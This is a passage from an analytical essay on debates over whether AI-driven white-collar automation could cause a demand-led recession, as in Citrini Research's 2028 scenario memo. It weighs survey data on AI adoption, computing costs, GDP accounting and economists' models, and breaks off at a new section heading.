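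Flight looked at daily use of AI at work because he thought the share of people who use it at all was the wrong measure. He reasoned that daily use would be turning sharply upward if AI were about to replace workers, but he found it "unexpectedly stable". It was low at first. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that in late 2024, 23% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week and 9% used it every workday.

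But daily use is a poor warning sign of displacement. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that the survey defined generative AI for respondents as AI that creates text, images, audio or video "in response to prompts", with ChatGPT as one example. An agent that works through a queue of invoices overnight has no employee typing prompts, so nobody may report it. The question also goes only to people with jobs. Suppose a company with 100 customer service staff installs an agent that answers most messages, and dismisses 60 of them. If the other 40 handle difficult calls without AI, the survey records no AI use at that company, and the 60 no longer answer questions about AI at work.

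A sharp rise in daily use wouldn't have proved that layoffs were coming either, because a lawyer who starts to use AI every day may get more done and keep her job.

Since Flight wrote, AI use has kept growing on almost every measure. The first four rows below come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, and the last from the polling company Gallup.

| Measure, among US workers | Earlier reading | Latest reading |
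|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for work at all | 33.3% (third quarter of 2024) | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Share of work hours in which AI helps | 4.1% (2024) | 6.3% (2026) |
| Share of work hours that AI saves | 1.6% (2024) | 2.2% (2026) |
| Use AI at work every day (Gallup) | 8% (second quarter of 2025) | 15% (second quarter of 2026) |

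In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming report that the share of workers who use AI dipped in late 2024, then rose by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points every quarter. The latest increase was among the smallest. These figures support Flight's claim that adoption wasn't accelerating out of control.

Gallup's figures for daily use fit his account less well. The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job* reported that daily use was 4% in 2023 and rose from 8% to 10% in a single quarter of 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives Gallup's figure for that autumn as 12%, and Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports a record 13% in February 2026, the month of Flight's note. The software vendor HatchWorks cites 15% for May. Daily use doubled from 4% to 8% in two years, then nearly doubled again in one. "Stable"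 was a doubtful description in February and is wrong now, although six out of seven workers still don't use AI every day.

Surveys of AI use disagree partly because they count different things. A Federal Reserve staff note summarized by TechInformed put adoption in late 2025 at 18% of firms, about 41% of workers, or 78% counting everyone whose employer has adopted AI. Even surveys of workers can show opposite trends. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, includes one survey in which use at work had fallen.

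Hours saved are closer to what matters for jobs than the number of users. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of working hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%, based on workers' own estimates. For a 40-hour week, 2.2% is 53 minutes. At that rate of growth, AI would be saving about 3% of working hours by June 2028. Even if employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, unemployment would rise by about half as much as in the memo. This is better evidence for Flight's argument than the daily-use series he chose, but it also misses work that an agent does alone, because the remaining workers save no time on that work and so have none to report.

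### The S-curve

Flight expects AI adoption to follow an S-curve, as earlier technologies did. Adoption starts slowly because the technology is expensive and little else works with it. It speeds up as costs fall, then levels off when the remaining customers have less to gain. Flight thinks investors watch the fast middle part and assume it will continue.

In the simplest version, the speed of adoption is *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of eventual users who have already adopted and *k* is a constant. Adoption is slow when *s* is small, because new users learn from existing ones, and when *s* is close to 1, because hardly anyone is left to join. Adoption is fastest when half of the eventual users have joined.

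Under this formula, AI adoption has yet to reach its fastest growth. If everyone eventually uses AI at work every day, Gallup's 15% figure means adoption is growing at about half its top speed. The formula also implies that the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor each year. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026 that ratio roughly doubled, from 8:92 to 15:85. Two more years at that rate would bring daily use to just over 40% in the spring of 2028, shortly before the date of the memo. If only 40% of workers ever become daily users, the same calculation gives about 31%. These are rough extrapolations from rounded survey figures, and daily use is not the same as job loss. But an S-curve is reassuring about 2028 only if adoption levels off early, and Flight doesn't say where he expects it to level off.

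*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), on the Equitable Growth site, offers some evidence of an early limit. It describes AI use as widespread but shallow. The researchers showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they did with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by most of the people who do them. Medical secretaries used it far less than their tasks would suggest, at 17% compared with a predicted 61%, probably because they handle sensitive records. Flight means this sort of obstacle when he mentions regulation and the cost of reorganizing. The researchers still expect use to deepen, since people who had used AI for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks.

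He also answers those who think AI is different because it can help build better AI, arguing that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption". A lab might use one model to design the next in a few months, and do it faster each time. But a hospital that wants to automate billing must still sign a contract, connect its records, satisfy regulators and retrain its staff, and faster progress at the lab doesn't by itself shorten any of those steps.

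The logic is correct, and it exposes a gap in any forecast that goes straight from better models to mass layoffs, but it doesn't show that adoption will be slow. Some of the delay comes from the limits of the technology. If a model can read badly kept records, the hospital doesn't have to clean them up first, and a coding agent can write the software that connects two old systems. Better AI won't make regulators meet sooner, but it could remove much of the technical work that delayed earlier technologies, including the telephone exchanges in Rajan's example.

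### When computing costs more than people

Flight also argues that even if every company were eager to automate, replacing white-collar work would take "orders of magnitude" more computing than the world uses now. Like Mowshowitz, he expects that demand to make computing more expensive. Once the computing for a task costs more than a person, companies would stop replacing people at that task. That would limit the memo's displacement spiral, which Citrini says has no brake.

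In his note of 17 February, Flight had given two reasons to expect computing to be scarce. Each further improvement in a model seemed to need disproportionately more computing, and chips and power plants can't copy themselves as software can. Memory chips already cost 660% more than in January 2025. He made an exception for breakthroughs that reduce the computing a model needs.

How far prices would have to rise depends on the task. Suppose a task takes two hours for someone on $180,000 a year, the salary of the product manager in the memo. At 2,000 working hours a year that is $90 an hour, or $180 for the task. An AI agent doing the same work might read 2 million tokens and write 50,000. A person then spends 15 minutes checking the result, which costs $22.50. Woolf's list of prices for September 2026 gives these costs:

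| Model | Computing for the task | Computing plus checking | Rise in computing prices at which the person is as cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fable 5.1 | $22.50 | $45.00 | 7 times |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | $4.50 | $27.00 | 35 times |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | $0.23 | $22.73 | 700 times |

The calculation leaves out the discount for rereading earlier text. On the other hand, an agent that fails and has to start again costs more, and the cheapest model may not be able to do the task at all. Even so, the price of computing would have to rise a great deal to save this employee's job.

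For someone on $20 an hour, the same two hours cost $40 and 15 minutes of checking costs $5, so Fable 5.1 stops being worthwhile once computing costs more than $35, a price rise of about 56%. When computing is scarce, the buyers who save the most with it can pay the most for it, and those are often the employers of well-paid professionals. Flight's limit would therefore protect low-paid workers first, whereas the fall in spending in the memo is severe because the layoffs hit high earners.

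The cost of a task also depends on how much computing it needs, not only on the price of computing. If the price of an hour on a chip triples but better models need only a fifth as many hours, the task becomes 40% cheaper. Something similar seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices even though memory was expensive. Vercel's customers paid less per token even as they used far more tokens.

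This is partial evidence against Flight's argument. Replacing much of the country's office work could require hundreds of times as much computing, and Vercel's figures are weak evidence about prices at that level of demand. A shortage might still slow automation for a year or two while supply catches up.

Companies are already trying to expand computing capacity. Flight cites $650 billion of annual spending on AI infrastructure, equal to 2% of US output, and about 2,800 planned data centers, each of which he estimates will take 18 months to build. A data center begun in the week of his note could open in August 2027, ten months before the memo's date. He uses the building boom as evidence that the economy is healthy, and it does create construction jobs. But it also eases the limit on computing capacity that his cost argument depends on.

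### The five conditions

Flight concludes that AI could cause a lasting fall in demand only if five conditions held together. Citrini's scenario doesn't include all of them.

- **Adoption speeds up markedly.** The memo assumes this. AI spreads from software to every company with office staff in about a year.
- **AI replaces nearly all labor.** The memo doesn't assume this. Most people in it still have jobs.
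- **The government does nothing to support incomes.** The memo assumes a weaker version, in which politicians are still arguing over proposals in June 2028 and help comes too late.
- **Investment absorbs almost none of the profits.** The memo assumes nearly the opposite about AI itself, since companies keep buying more of it throughout the recession. Citrini must suppose that this spending does too little for other businesses to make up for the lost wages. Flight thinks that conflicts with the national accounts, an argument that Tyler Cowen and Brian Albrecht also made.
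- **Computing expands without limit.** The memo largely assumes this, since no shortage of chips holds back its agents.

The second condition is too strict, because demand falls in ordinary recessions without nearly all labor being replaced. Flight's list makes more sense for the "sustained" fall he describes, which continues for many years after governments and investors have had time to respond. Citrini's scenario covers little more than two years, and a crisis that short could begin and end without meeting his conditions.

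## Tyler Cowen and Brian Albrecht: whether spending can collapse while output grows

The economist Brian Albrecht was more interested in the memo's accounting than in how fast companies adopt AI. He wrote that ghost GDP is "not a thing", since every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone. Tyler Cowen agreed that demand would not collapse, and gave reasons why people would want to spend that income.

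Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a given period. Statisticians can add up what firms produce, what people earn by producing it, or what buyers spend on it, and apart from measurement errors the three totals must match. When a café sells a coffee for $5, output rises by $5, a customer has spent $5, and the barista, the landlord, the suppliers and the owner share $5 of income. Economists divide the spending into four parts:

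GDP = C + I + G + NX

Here C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, and NX is exports minus imports. The equation is an identity, meaning it is true by definition.

In the memo, a cluster of processors in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. Someone owns the cluster and collects the revenue, and Albrecht complains that Citrini never asks where that money goes. Citadel Securities had made the same point two days earlier, arguing that at least one of the four kinds of spending must rise if output rises. The economist Basil Halperin, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, also doubted that the economy could run out of spending, because "the income has to go somewhere."

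### What the identity does not rule out

The identity also holds in a slump, as it did throughout the Great Depression. Suppose automation leaves households spending $50 less in the earlier example of a small economy that produces $1,000 of goods a week. If nobody else spends more, $50 worth of goods goes unsold. Statisticians count unsold goods as investment by the firm that made them, so the accounts for that week still show $1,000 of output, income and spending. But the firm didn't want the extra stock, so it makes less the next week, and the accounts balance at perhaps $950.

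So the identity refutes the phrase "ghost GDP", but it can't rule out a recession. It would refute the whole scenario only if Citrini had described output growing while all four kinds of spending fell. In CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), growth comes before the collapse. During 2026, nominal GDP grows at a mid-to-high single-digit rate, and companies invest record profits in computing. By the second quarter of 2027, real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row.

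Albrecht also objects that the memo needs consumption to collapse while investment booms. The GDP identity allows both, and GDP falls if consumption drops by more than investment rises, as it does in the memo's recession.

A data center that nobody ends up using may be the closest thing to ghost GDP in real accounts. Columbia Business School's *660 Billion Disconnect Between Corporate Accounting and GDP* explains that investment counts as growth as soon as a company spends the money, whether or not the building proves useful. That money still circulates, because the company pays electricians and suppliers to build the data center.

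### Following the $30 million

In the memo's example, a company replaces some of its staff with AI, and its workers lose $30 million a year in wages. The company pays $15 million of that to AI suppliers and can keep the other $15 million as profit or pass it on to customers through lower prices.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that households spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of wages and owners spend 40 cents of each extra dollar of profit. The workers then cut their spending by $27 million. The table shows how much of this cut other people's spending replaces in the first round, before the effects spread further. It assumes that customers spend 90 cents of each dollar they save through lower prices.

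| What happens to the $30 million | New spending in the US | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| AI suppliers invest their $15 million; the company's owners keep the rest | $21 million | down $6 million |
| AI suppliers invest their $15 million; customers get lower prices | $28.5 million | up $1.5 million |
| AI suppliers invest, but $8 million of it buys imported chips; the company's owners keep the rest | $13 million | down $14 million |
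| The owners of the AI suppliers and of the company keep everything as profit | $12 million | down $15 million |

The same layoffs can therefore raise total spending slightly or cut it by half of the lost wages. The result depends on whether competition lowers prices for customers and on what the AI suppliers do with their revenue. The suppliers can also spend more than they earn. In the first row, the gap would close if they borrowed another $6 million to build data centers, but it would return once they stopped borrowing.

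Citrini's memo says that every dollar saved on staff went into AI, but in its own example only half does. If all $30 million went to AI suppliers, and they spent it in the United States, total spending would rise by $3 million, so a bigger AI boom makes the scenario's recession harder to explain.

Zvi Mowshowitz also noticed this in *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought*, where he summarized the premise as AI wiping out jobs and profit margins without "buying anything outside the sector". But data centers need concrete, cables and electricity, and in the memo itself, GE Vernova, a maker of power turbines, is sold out until 2040. The people who make turbines also spend money outside the sector, for example at restaurants.

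Imports are a better defense of the memo. When an American company buys an imported chip, the purchase adds to investment and subtracts the same amount from net exports, so it adds nothing to American GDP. In the memo, the economies of Taiwan and South Korea do very well while the American one shrinks. Some of the money that American companies used to pay their staff now goes to people in those two countries. It is still someone's income, as Albrecht says, but they may not spend it in the United States.

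### Albrecht's brake: falling prices

Albrecht argues that prices are the brake that Citrini says the displacement spiral lacks. When AI makes a service easier to supply, its price falls and people buy more of it. He accepts that panics and downward spirals happen, but regards them as exceptions that need a specific explanation, which he thinks Citrini doesn't offer.

His argument works well against the memo's chapters on friction. When a software company loses revenue, its customers' costs fall by the same amount. If the commission on a $500,000 house drops from 3% to 1%, the agent loses $10,000 and the buyer or seller gains it. When shoppers' AI agents avoid card fees, shops keep the money American Express loses. Citrini describes the losses in detail but mostly leaves out the gains. These changes could ruin particular companies, but on their own they are no reason to expect total spending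 to fall.

The argument is weaker for the economy as a whole. A lower price for travel booking attracts customers because booking is cheaper relative to their incomes. But wages are prices too, so if all prices and wages fall by 10%, a worker who earned $1,000 a week earns $900, and groceries that cost $100 cost $90. She can't buy any more than before, and her mortgage payment is the same. Albrecht rightly warns against drawing conclusions about the whole economy from a few software companies, and the same warning applies to a single market.

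He also overstates his case when he says that Citrini doesn't explain why the brake would fail. In the memo, professionals who still have jobs save more out of fear, and lenders lose money on software companies. These effects may not be strong enough, but they are the kind of explanation he asks for.

He also points out that the memo describes a great deal of new activity, with AI use growing tenfold in a few months, while claiming that the economy is stagnating. By March 2027, the typical American in the memo uses 400,000 tokens a day. At OpenAI's September 2026 price for GPT-6 Luna, that would cost at most 20 cents a day, or $73 a year, so people could use far more AI without spending much on it. The benefit to the economy would have to come from what they did with the money and time they saved.

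Albrecht also argues from comparative advantage that people would still have work, because they would remain the cheaper choice for some tasks. But that argument is about whether jobs would exist, and those jobs might pay much less.

### Cowen's case for continued spending

Cowen answers "No" to the question in the title of his Marginal Revolution post, *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things people can.) He gives several reasons that depend on different assumptions, so they need to be considered separately.

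Cowen first considers that people might delay purchases if AI makes prices fall quickly. If prices were 10% lower next year, $100 would buy about 11% more. He replies that AI would also create goods that people badly want now. When everything is plentiful later, one more purchase will add less to their lives, so they have a reason to spend early. This argument is persuasive for people who have money, but it barely applies to the memo's product manager, who cuts back because she has lost three-quarters of her pay. Cowen claims that spending would survive even permanent job loss, but his example is someone who buys better vegetable seeds for the garden, which would replace little of the product manager's old spending.

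His next reason is the Pigou effect, named after the British economist Arthur Pigou. When prices fall, the money people already hold buys more, so they are richer and can spend more. If prices fall by 20%, a household with $20,000 in the bank can buy what used to cost $25,000. This effect limits the fall in spending even if wages fall as fast as prices, which Albrecht's argument can't establish because it covers only a single market.

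The effect is probably small, though. If the household spends 5 cents a year of each extra dollar of wealth, its $5,000 gain adds only $250 a year to its spending. Falling prices would also raise the buying power of the product manager's $45,000 to $56,250, which is still less than a third of her old salary. And because bank deposits largely correspond to loans, the fall in prices that makes savers richer makes borrowers poorer, since they owe the same number of dollars. Borrowers often have less room to keep spending.

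Cowen also expects the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to be able to raise spending by lowering interest rates and putting more money into the economy. People will want to invest that money when AI offers so many opportunities. The usual reason to doubt this is a liquidity trap, in which interest rates are already so low that people hold any extra money. Cowen says such a trap requires "a pretty miserable environment" for both investment and consumption, which is hard to reconcile with an AI boom.

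The memo's own figures support his point. The yield on ten-year US government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2% in the four months after October 2026, which still leaves long-term rates well above zero. But lower rates might not save many jobs. They also make it cheaper to borrow for a data center or an AI system, so the Federal Reserve could support total spending while companies continued to replace staff. That would rebut the claim about aggregate demand but not the one about white-collar careers.

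Cowen turns to Say's Law, the principle that producing goods creates the income needed to buy them, only after these arguments. The standard objection is that people can earn income without spending it, which leaves goods unsold. Cowen addresses this by first arguing that people won't hoard their money, and then says that Say's Law holds. If he is wrong about hoarding, Say's Law won't support his conclusion.

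His most convincing argument is that the owners of AI can't collect billions from many new goods unless prices are low enough for most people to buy them. "Otherwise, where do you think all the AI revenue is coming from?" he asks. The investment adviser Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom* raises a similar question about companies that buy AI agents, which also need customers. The argument is hard to rebut in the long run, but in the short run investors can pay for data centers in expectation of revenue that never arrives. That construction would add to GDP until investors noticed and the boom ended.

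Cowen also doesn't assume that AI companies would keep most of the gains, because income tends to go to whoever owns what is scarce, which might be electricity or land rather than software. He imagines regions with power and data centers getting rich while people elsewhere are slow to move there, as happened when factories closed in the American Rust Belt. He thinks that would be a real concern, though it is nothing like the memo's collapse. In a later Marginal Revolution post, *More on the economics of AGI*, he approvingly quoted Citadel Securities' list of five conditions for a lasting fall in demand.

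### How much spending would need replacing

Albrecht says that spending on data centers absorbs the income that moves from workers to owners. He puts US output at $28 trillion, so a fall in the labor share from 56% to 46% would move about $2.8 trillion a year from wages to profits. If owners spend 50 cents less of each dollar than workers do, consumption would fall by $1.4 trillion. For AI investment to fill that gap by itself, it would have to more than triple from the $650 billion a year that Citadel Securities cited.

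In Citrini Research's memo, the largest cloud companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centers, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year, which is at most $150 billion more than the actual figure from February 2026. Even if owners spent only 20 cents less per dollar than workers, the gap would be $560 billion. The comparison is rough, because the labor share in the memo starts falling in 2024 and other companies invest in AI too. But it suggests that the memo's recession is arithmetically possible on its own numbers, despite the boom.

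It also shows how much the result depends on what owners do, and there is some evidence on that. In EconoFact's July podcast *The Economy and the Tenuously Resilient Consumer* (2026), the economist Mark Zandi said that consumption had grown by 4% among the top fifth of Americans by income and not at all among everyone else. He attributed part of that growth to rising share prices, especially those of AI companies. According to the memo, the top fifth accounts for about 65% of consumer spending, so the growth in their spending alone would have raised total consumption by about 2.6%.

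So although machines may buy nothing, the shareholders of the companies that own them clearly spend money. Many of these shareholders are also well-paid professionals, who would lose their salaries in the memo's scenario while their shares rose. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, judged that the stock market had supported spending more than AI construction had. That support is fragile, as Zandi warned, because it can disappear when share prices fall, as they do in the memo.

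High earners in the memo live on their savings for two or three quarters after losing their jobs, which gives other spending some time to grow. But if companies hold their extra profits for a year while they decide what to build, sales can fall, giving them a reason not to build. The identity doesn't determine whether other spending will grow before sales fall.

### What van Geelen and Shah replied

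James van Geelen answered his critics on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast on 27 February, five days after publication. According to StationLM's transcript, *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), he gave the scenario a probability of perhaps 10% to 15%. The memo had not given one. He said his own central expectation was "probably a lot closer" to his critics'. He thought disruption on this scale would more likely take 5 to 15 years than the memo's two or three. But he still thought the scenario was worth considering, and he worried that so many people seemed sure everything would be fine.

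That longer timetable considerably weakens the argument about demand. Spread over ten years, a $1.4 trillion gap would require $140 billion of new spending each year, about half a percent of GDP. Investment, lower prices and government policy are much more likely to provide that than to fill the whole gap in two years.

He conceded less on adoption. He agreed with Citadel Securities that AI's ability to improve itself doesn't mean companies will adopt it just as fast. But he said the S-curve tracks the wrong thing, because it counts how many people use AI and not how much AI can do for each of them. His example was spellcheck, which spread as a new feature in software that people already had. An AI agent could spread the same way, without having to find new users. He also objected to using the 11% rise in software job postings as evidence, because the total includes jobs for AI engineers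 whose products might replace other programmers.

Joe Weisenthal, one of the hosts, suggested that the government would have more room to spend if AI raised productivity and held down inflation. Van Geelen agreed, but wanted officials to work out a plan beforehand and collect better data on white-collar jobs.

Alap Shah debated Brett Winton of the investment firm ARK in *AI Debate With Citrini Report Co-Author* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Brainstorm released on 11 March. Winton argued much as Albrecht did that money a company stops paying its staff goes into data centers and the growth of AI companies. He added that GDP growth of 10% would make the memo's combination of high unemployment, falling share prices and falling house prices impossible. But the memo's scenario has no such growth in 2028, so the growth argument does not refute it.

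Shah argued that AI can replace human intelligence at a hundredth or a thousandth of the cost, and that this threatens an economy built on well-paid professionals spending their salaries. He expected new companies to appear but employ far fewer people per dollar of revenue. He worried that jobs would disappear before the economy created enough new ones.

If AI costs a hundredth as much as the labor it replaces, as he estimates, the sample company pays $300,000, not $15 million, to replace $30 million of labor. Almost all of the savings go to the company's owners or its customers. If competition passes the savings on as lower prices, total spending hardly changes. If the owners keep them, total spending falls by about $15 million. Very cheap AI therefore makes competition among ordinary companies more important and leaves AI suppliers little of this revenue to invest.

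On the podcast, Shah also discussed a contract on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, that put the chance of the "Citrini scenario" at 16%. He thought that was too high, but said even a 10% chance would justify serious preparation. According to the terms Weisenthal had read out on Odd Lots, when the contract stood at 11.6%, it would pay out if any three of five things happened, including unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. The contract was a loose test of the memo, because an ordinary financial crash might be enough to meet those terms.

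Shah's main answer to who would spend the money was the windfall tax he had proposed to Bloomberg. He conceded Albrecht's point about ghost GDP by relying on a tax, since a government can only tax income that someone has received. In the table's first row, where AI suppliers invest their share and the company's owners keep the rest, spending falls by $6 million. Each dollar moved from those owners to the dismissed workers adds 50 cents of spending, so closing the gap would take a $12 million transfer, or 80% of what the owners gained.

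Shah later developed the idea into an "American Prosperity Compact". *The Compact Is the Cage*, a hostile reply in the newsletter Man & Machine, describes the plan as a national fund that pays every American a dividend, plus higher corporate taxes, including one that rises as a company replaces workers with AI. It objects that companies would move their profits abroad, and notes that Shah himself says the plan needs closer tax coordination between countries.

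## Alex Imas: a model in which automation does shrink the economy

Noah Smith complained in Noahpinion that Citrini used no explicit model. Alex Imas had already set one out in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* He found conditions under which automation would shrink an economy, but concluded that they would probably not hold in practice. Imas is an economics professor at the University of Chicago and later also became Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

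Albrecht counted the essay among the responses that refuted Citrini's scenario, while noting that it came "a month earlier". The gap was closer to six weeks, since Fornaro and Wolf, in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a column for the economics site VoxEU, date the essay to 8 January 2026, and the memo came out on 22 February. Imas was therefore not answering Citrini, and his essay supports the memo more than Albrecht's summary suggests.

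### Fish and coconuts

Imas starts with an imaginary island, an example Tom Cunningham suggested. A hundred workers and ten owners live on the island and eat fish and coconuts. The owners provide the nets and ladders, and the workers spend everything they earn. Each owner is full after ten fish and ten coconuts a day.

Then someone invents nets that catch fish by themselves. The fishers move to the coconut groves, where they still earn wages, and they may even be better off because fish is now cheap. But when a second machine picks the coconuts, the workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200 between them, so they have no reason to build more machines.

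Albrecht's accounting identity holds on this island, where output, income and spending all equal 200 items a day. The island is poor because the owners want no more goods and nobody else has an income. Both conditions are extreme. One reader commented under the essay that somebody has to make the coconut harvester, so some wages would survive.

### The formula

In the model, people spend a certain amount whatever their income, which Imas calls baseline consumption. They also spend part of each dollar they earn. How much they spend on average depends on who earns it:

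average propensity = labor share × workers' propensity + (1 − labor share) × owners' propensity

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average propensity)

The division is there because one person's spending is another person's income. If people spend 62 cents of each dollar on average, $1 of baseline consumption gives someone else $1 of income. That person spends 62 cents, whoever receives the 62 cents spends 38 cents, and so on, until total spending reaches $2.63. Firms in this model produce only what they can sell and leave the rest of their machines idle.

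Imas gives this example, in which AI takes over nearly all work and prices fall by 30%:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 60% | 5% |
| Workers' propensity to consume | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Owners' propensity to consume | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average propensity | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52 |

Output falls by almost half even though the economy could produce far more than before.

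Imas's least obvious assumption, in the fifth row, is that demand is satiated, meaning that people eventually have enough toasters and cars and stop buying more, however cheap they get. When prices fall by 30%, the same money buys 43% more, but baseline consumption rises by only 5%.

That assumption matters a lot. With baseline consumption at 40, output shrinks once the labor share drops below 57%, only three points under its starting level. If baseline consumption rose by the full 43%, the labor share could fall to about 37% before output shrank. If baseline consumption slightly more than doubled, output would grow even if workers earned nothing. *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (2024), a simulation study from the University of Sydney, also found a threshold, a ratio of AI capital to labor above which even rapid job creation could not stop consumption from falling. The researchers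 expect the threshold to differ between economies.

Imas takes his evidence for satiation from a post by the economist Luis Garicano about artificial light. Lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800. By the 1990s the real price had fallen by a factor of 40,000, and people did not use 40,000 times as much light. But the reader who asked about the harvester looked up the increase in use and put it at about 13,000 times per person. If that is right, real spending on light fell by about two-thirds, but people went on wanting more light for a very long time, which makes it a poor example of a good that people soon have enough of.

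Albrecht gives reasons to doubt the other extreme number, the 5% labor share. He argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital can take nearly all income only if its return stays above depreciation plus the reward savers demand, however much capital there already is. Fast progress makes that harder because next year's chips reduce the value of this year's. This is a good objection to Imas's example, but it barely affects the memo's scenario, in which workers still receive 46% of income.

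### The memo's numbers in Imas's formula

Citrini's figures fit easily into Imas's formula, though he did not apply it to the memo. The result is only an illustration, because he chose the propensities as example values.

When the labor share falls from 56% to 46%, the average propensity drops from 0.592 to 0.522. If baseline consumption stays the same, output falls by about 15%. To keep output unchanged, baseline consumption would have to rise by about 17%. Roughly half of the 15% is direct, since a tenth of national income moves to people who spend 70 cents less of each dollar. The other half comes from shops and restaurants losing customers and then having less to spend. If owners spend 40 cents of each dollar instead of 20, output still falls by more than 13%.

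So the formula supports Citrini's claim that a shift of income from workers to owners can cause a recession, but it gives a much deeper recession than the memo seems to describe. US output fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007–09, when unemployment peaked at 10%, close to the memo's 10.2%. A 15% fall would be nearly four times as large. Citrini is unlikely to have underestimated the damage, so the simple formula probably leaves out something that keeps spending up.

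### Where the savings go

The model leaves out investment. The owners in Imas's table spend 20 cents of each dollar, and the other 80 cents drop out of the model. He calls this a strong assumption and makes it only to isolate the effect of moving income from workers to owners. In a real economy, the owners' savings go into banks, bonds and shares. When people want to save more, interest rates fall, and cheaper borrowing encourages firms to invest. If rates fall far enough, firms invest everything that households save, and total spending doesn't drop.

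Imas therefore adds investment, which starts at 15% of output in his second example. The capital stock is worth three years of output. After automation, investment would have to rise to more than 50% of output to keep the economy at its old size. He thinks that is unrealistic unless many new profitable projects appear. Firms that expect weak sales will invest less, which weakens sales further, and output settles at about 37. One way to reach his figure is to set baseline consumption at 23 and assume firms keep investing 15% of output, since 23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) is about 37. The slump is worse than in the simple version because firms now cut spending too.

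In this model, automation shrinks the economy through weak demand only if interest rates can't fall far enough for investment to use up the extra savings. Rates have a floor near zero because savers can hold cash instead of lending at a loss. Imas also mentions a shortage of safe assets as a possible obstacle.

With Citrini's numbers, investment would have to rise much less, from 15% to 22% of output, or by about $2 trillion a year in the United States. That is a lot of money to find in two years, but far less than half of the economy. If firms kept investing 15% of a shrinking total, output would fall by about 21%. Bond yields in CitriniResearch's memo stay well above zero, so nothing suggests that interest rates have reached a floor. The narrator instead complains that even cutting rates to zero would not change the fact that an AI agent does a product manager's work for $200 a month.

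The economist Joseph Steinberg disputed the memo's prediction of an investment boom. Albrecht quotes him as writing that investing in AI makes sense only "if there is income to buy the things the AI is generating." This is a problem for Citrini's scenario, in which cloud companies keep building data centers while the businesses they serve lose customers. In Imas's second example, firms stop investing for the same reason, and output falls further. Steinberg's point therefore makes a lasting boom during a consumer slump less plausible, but the slump itself is still possible. Even the boom could last for a while, since the memo's companies buy AI to cut costs.

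### What the central bank does

Imas wrote that he had not seen any discussion of a collapse in demand in the research behind forecasts of AI-driven growth. Many models rule it out by assumption. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for example, fixes the size of the workforce and lets wages adjust until everyone has a job, so displacement only means that machines take over some tasks. But the idea that automation could shrink the economy was not new. Trammell and Korinek's survey of long-run theories, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, notes that AI could even make growth negative in standard growth models. Fornaro and Wolf's *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021) had warned of lasting unemployment if governments and central banks did not support spending.

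Fornaro and Wolf (2026) returned to the question after the memo, in the working paper behind their VoxEU column. In their model, workers spend all their wages, owners enjoy holding wealth for its own sake, and dollar wages change slowly. AI raises the share of tasks that capital can do, which makes the economy more productive and shifts income to the owners.

If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, output is multiplied by the old capital share divided by the new one. In their example, the capital share rises from 40% to 43%, and the economy ends up producing about 7% less, though it could eventually produce 10% more. This can happen even without a floor under interest rates, if the central bank fails to cut them. In the memo, the capital share rises from 44% to 54%, which by the same rule would reduce output by about 19%. Imas's formula gives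 similar results, which is unsurprising, since both models rely on owners spending less than workers.

If the central bank aims for full employment instead, the same automation causes a boom. Firms initially invest heavily to use the new technology, which raises the interest rate needed for full employment. Workers' spending drops at first, then rises above its old level as output grows. The interest-rate floor becomes a danger later, after the investment rush has passed. Workers' smaller share of income then holds back consumption, and the rate needed for full employment may fall below zero.

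This timing conflicts with Citrini's scenario, in which the economy is in recession little more than a year after the first AI layoffs. Fornaro and Wolf expect investment to be strongest in that period and interest rates to be far above their floor. A slump that early would happen only if the Federal Reserve failed to act.

A central bank might hesitate to allow the inflation needed to keep everyone employed. When machines take over tasks, employers want fewer workers at the old wage, so real wages must fall at first if everyone is to stay employed. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise instead. A central bank that refused to allow the extra inflation would have to accept some unemployment. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labor, which would both lower firms' costs and raise workers' incomes. They do not predict a slump or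 call it the most likely outcome.

### Saving too little

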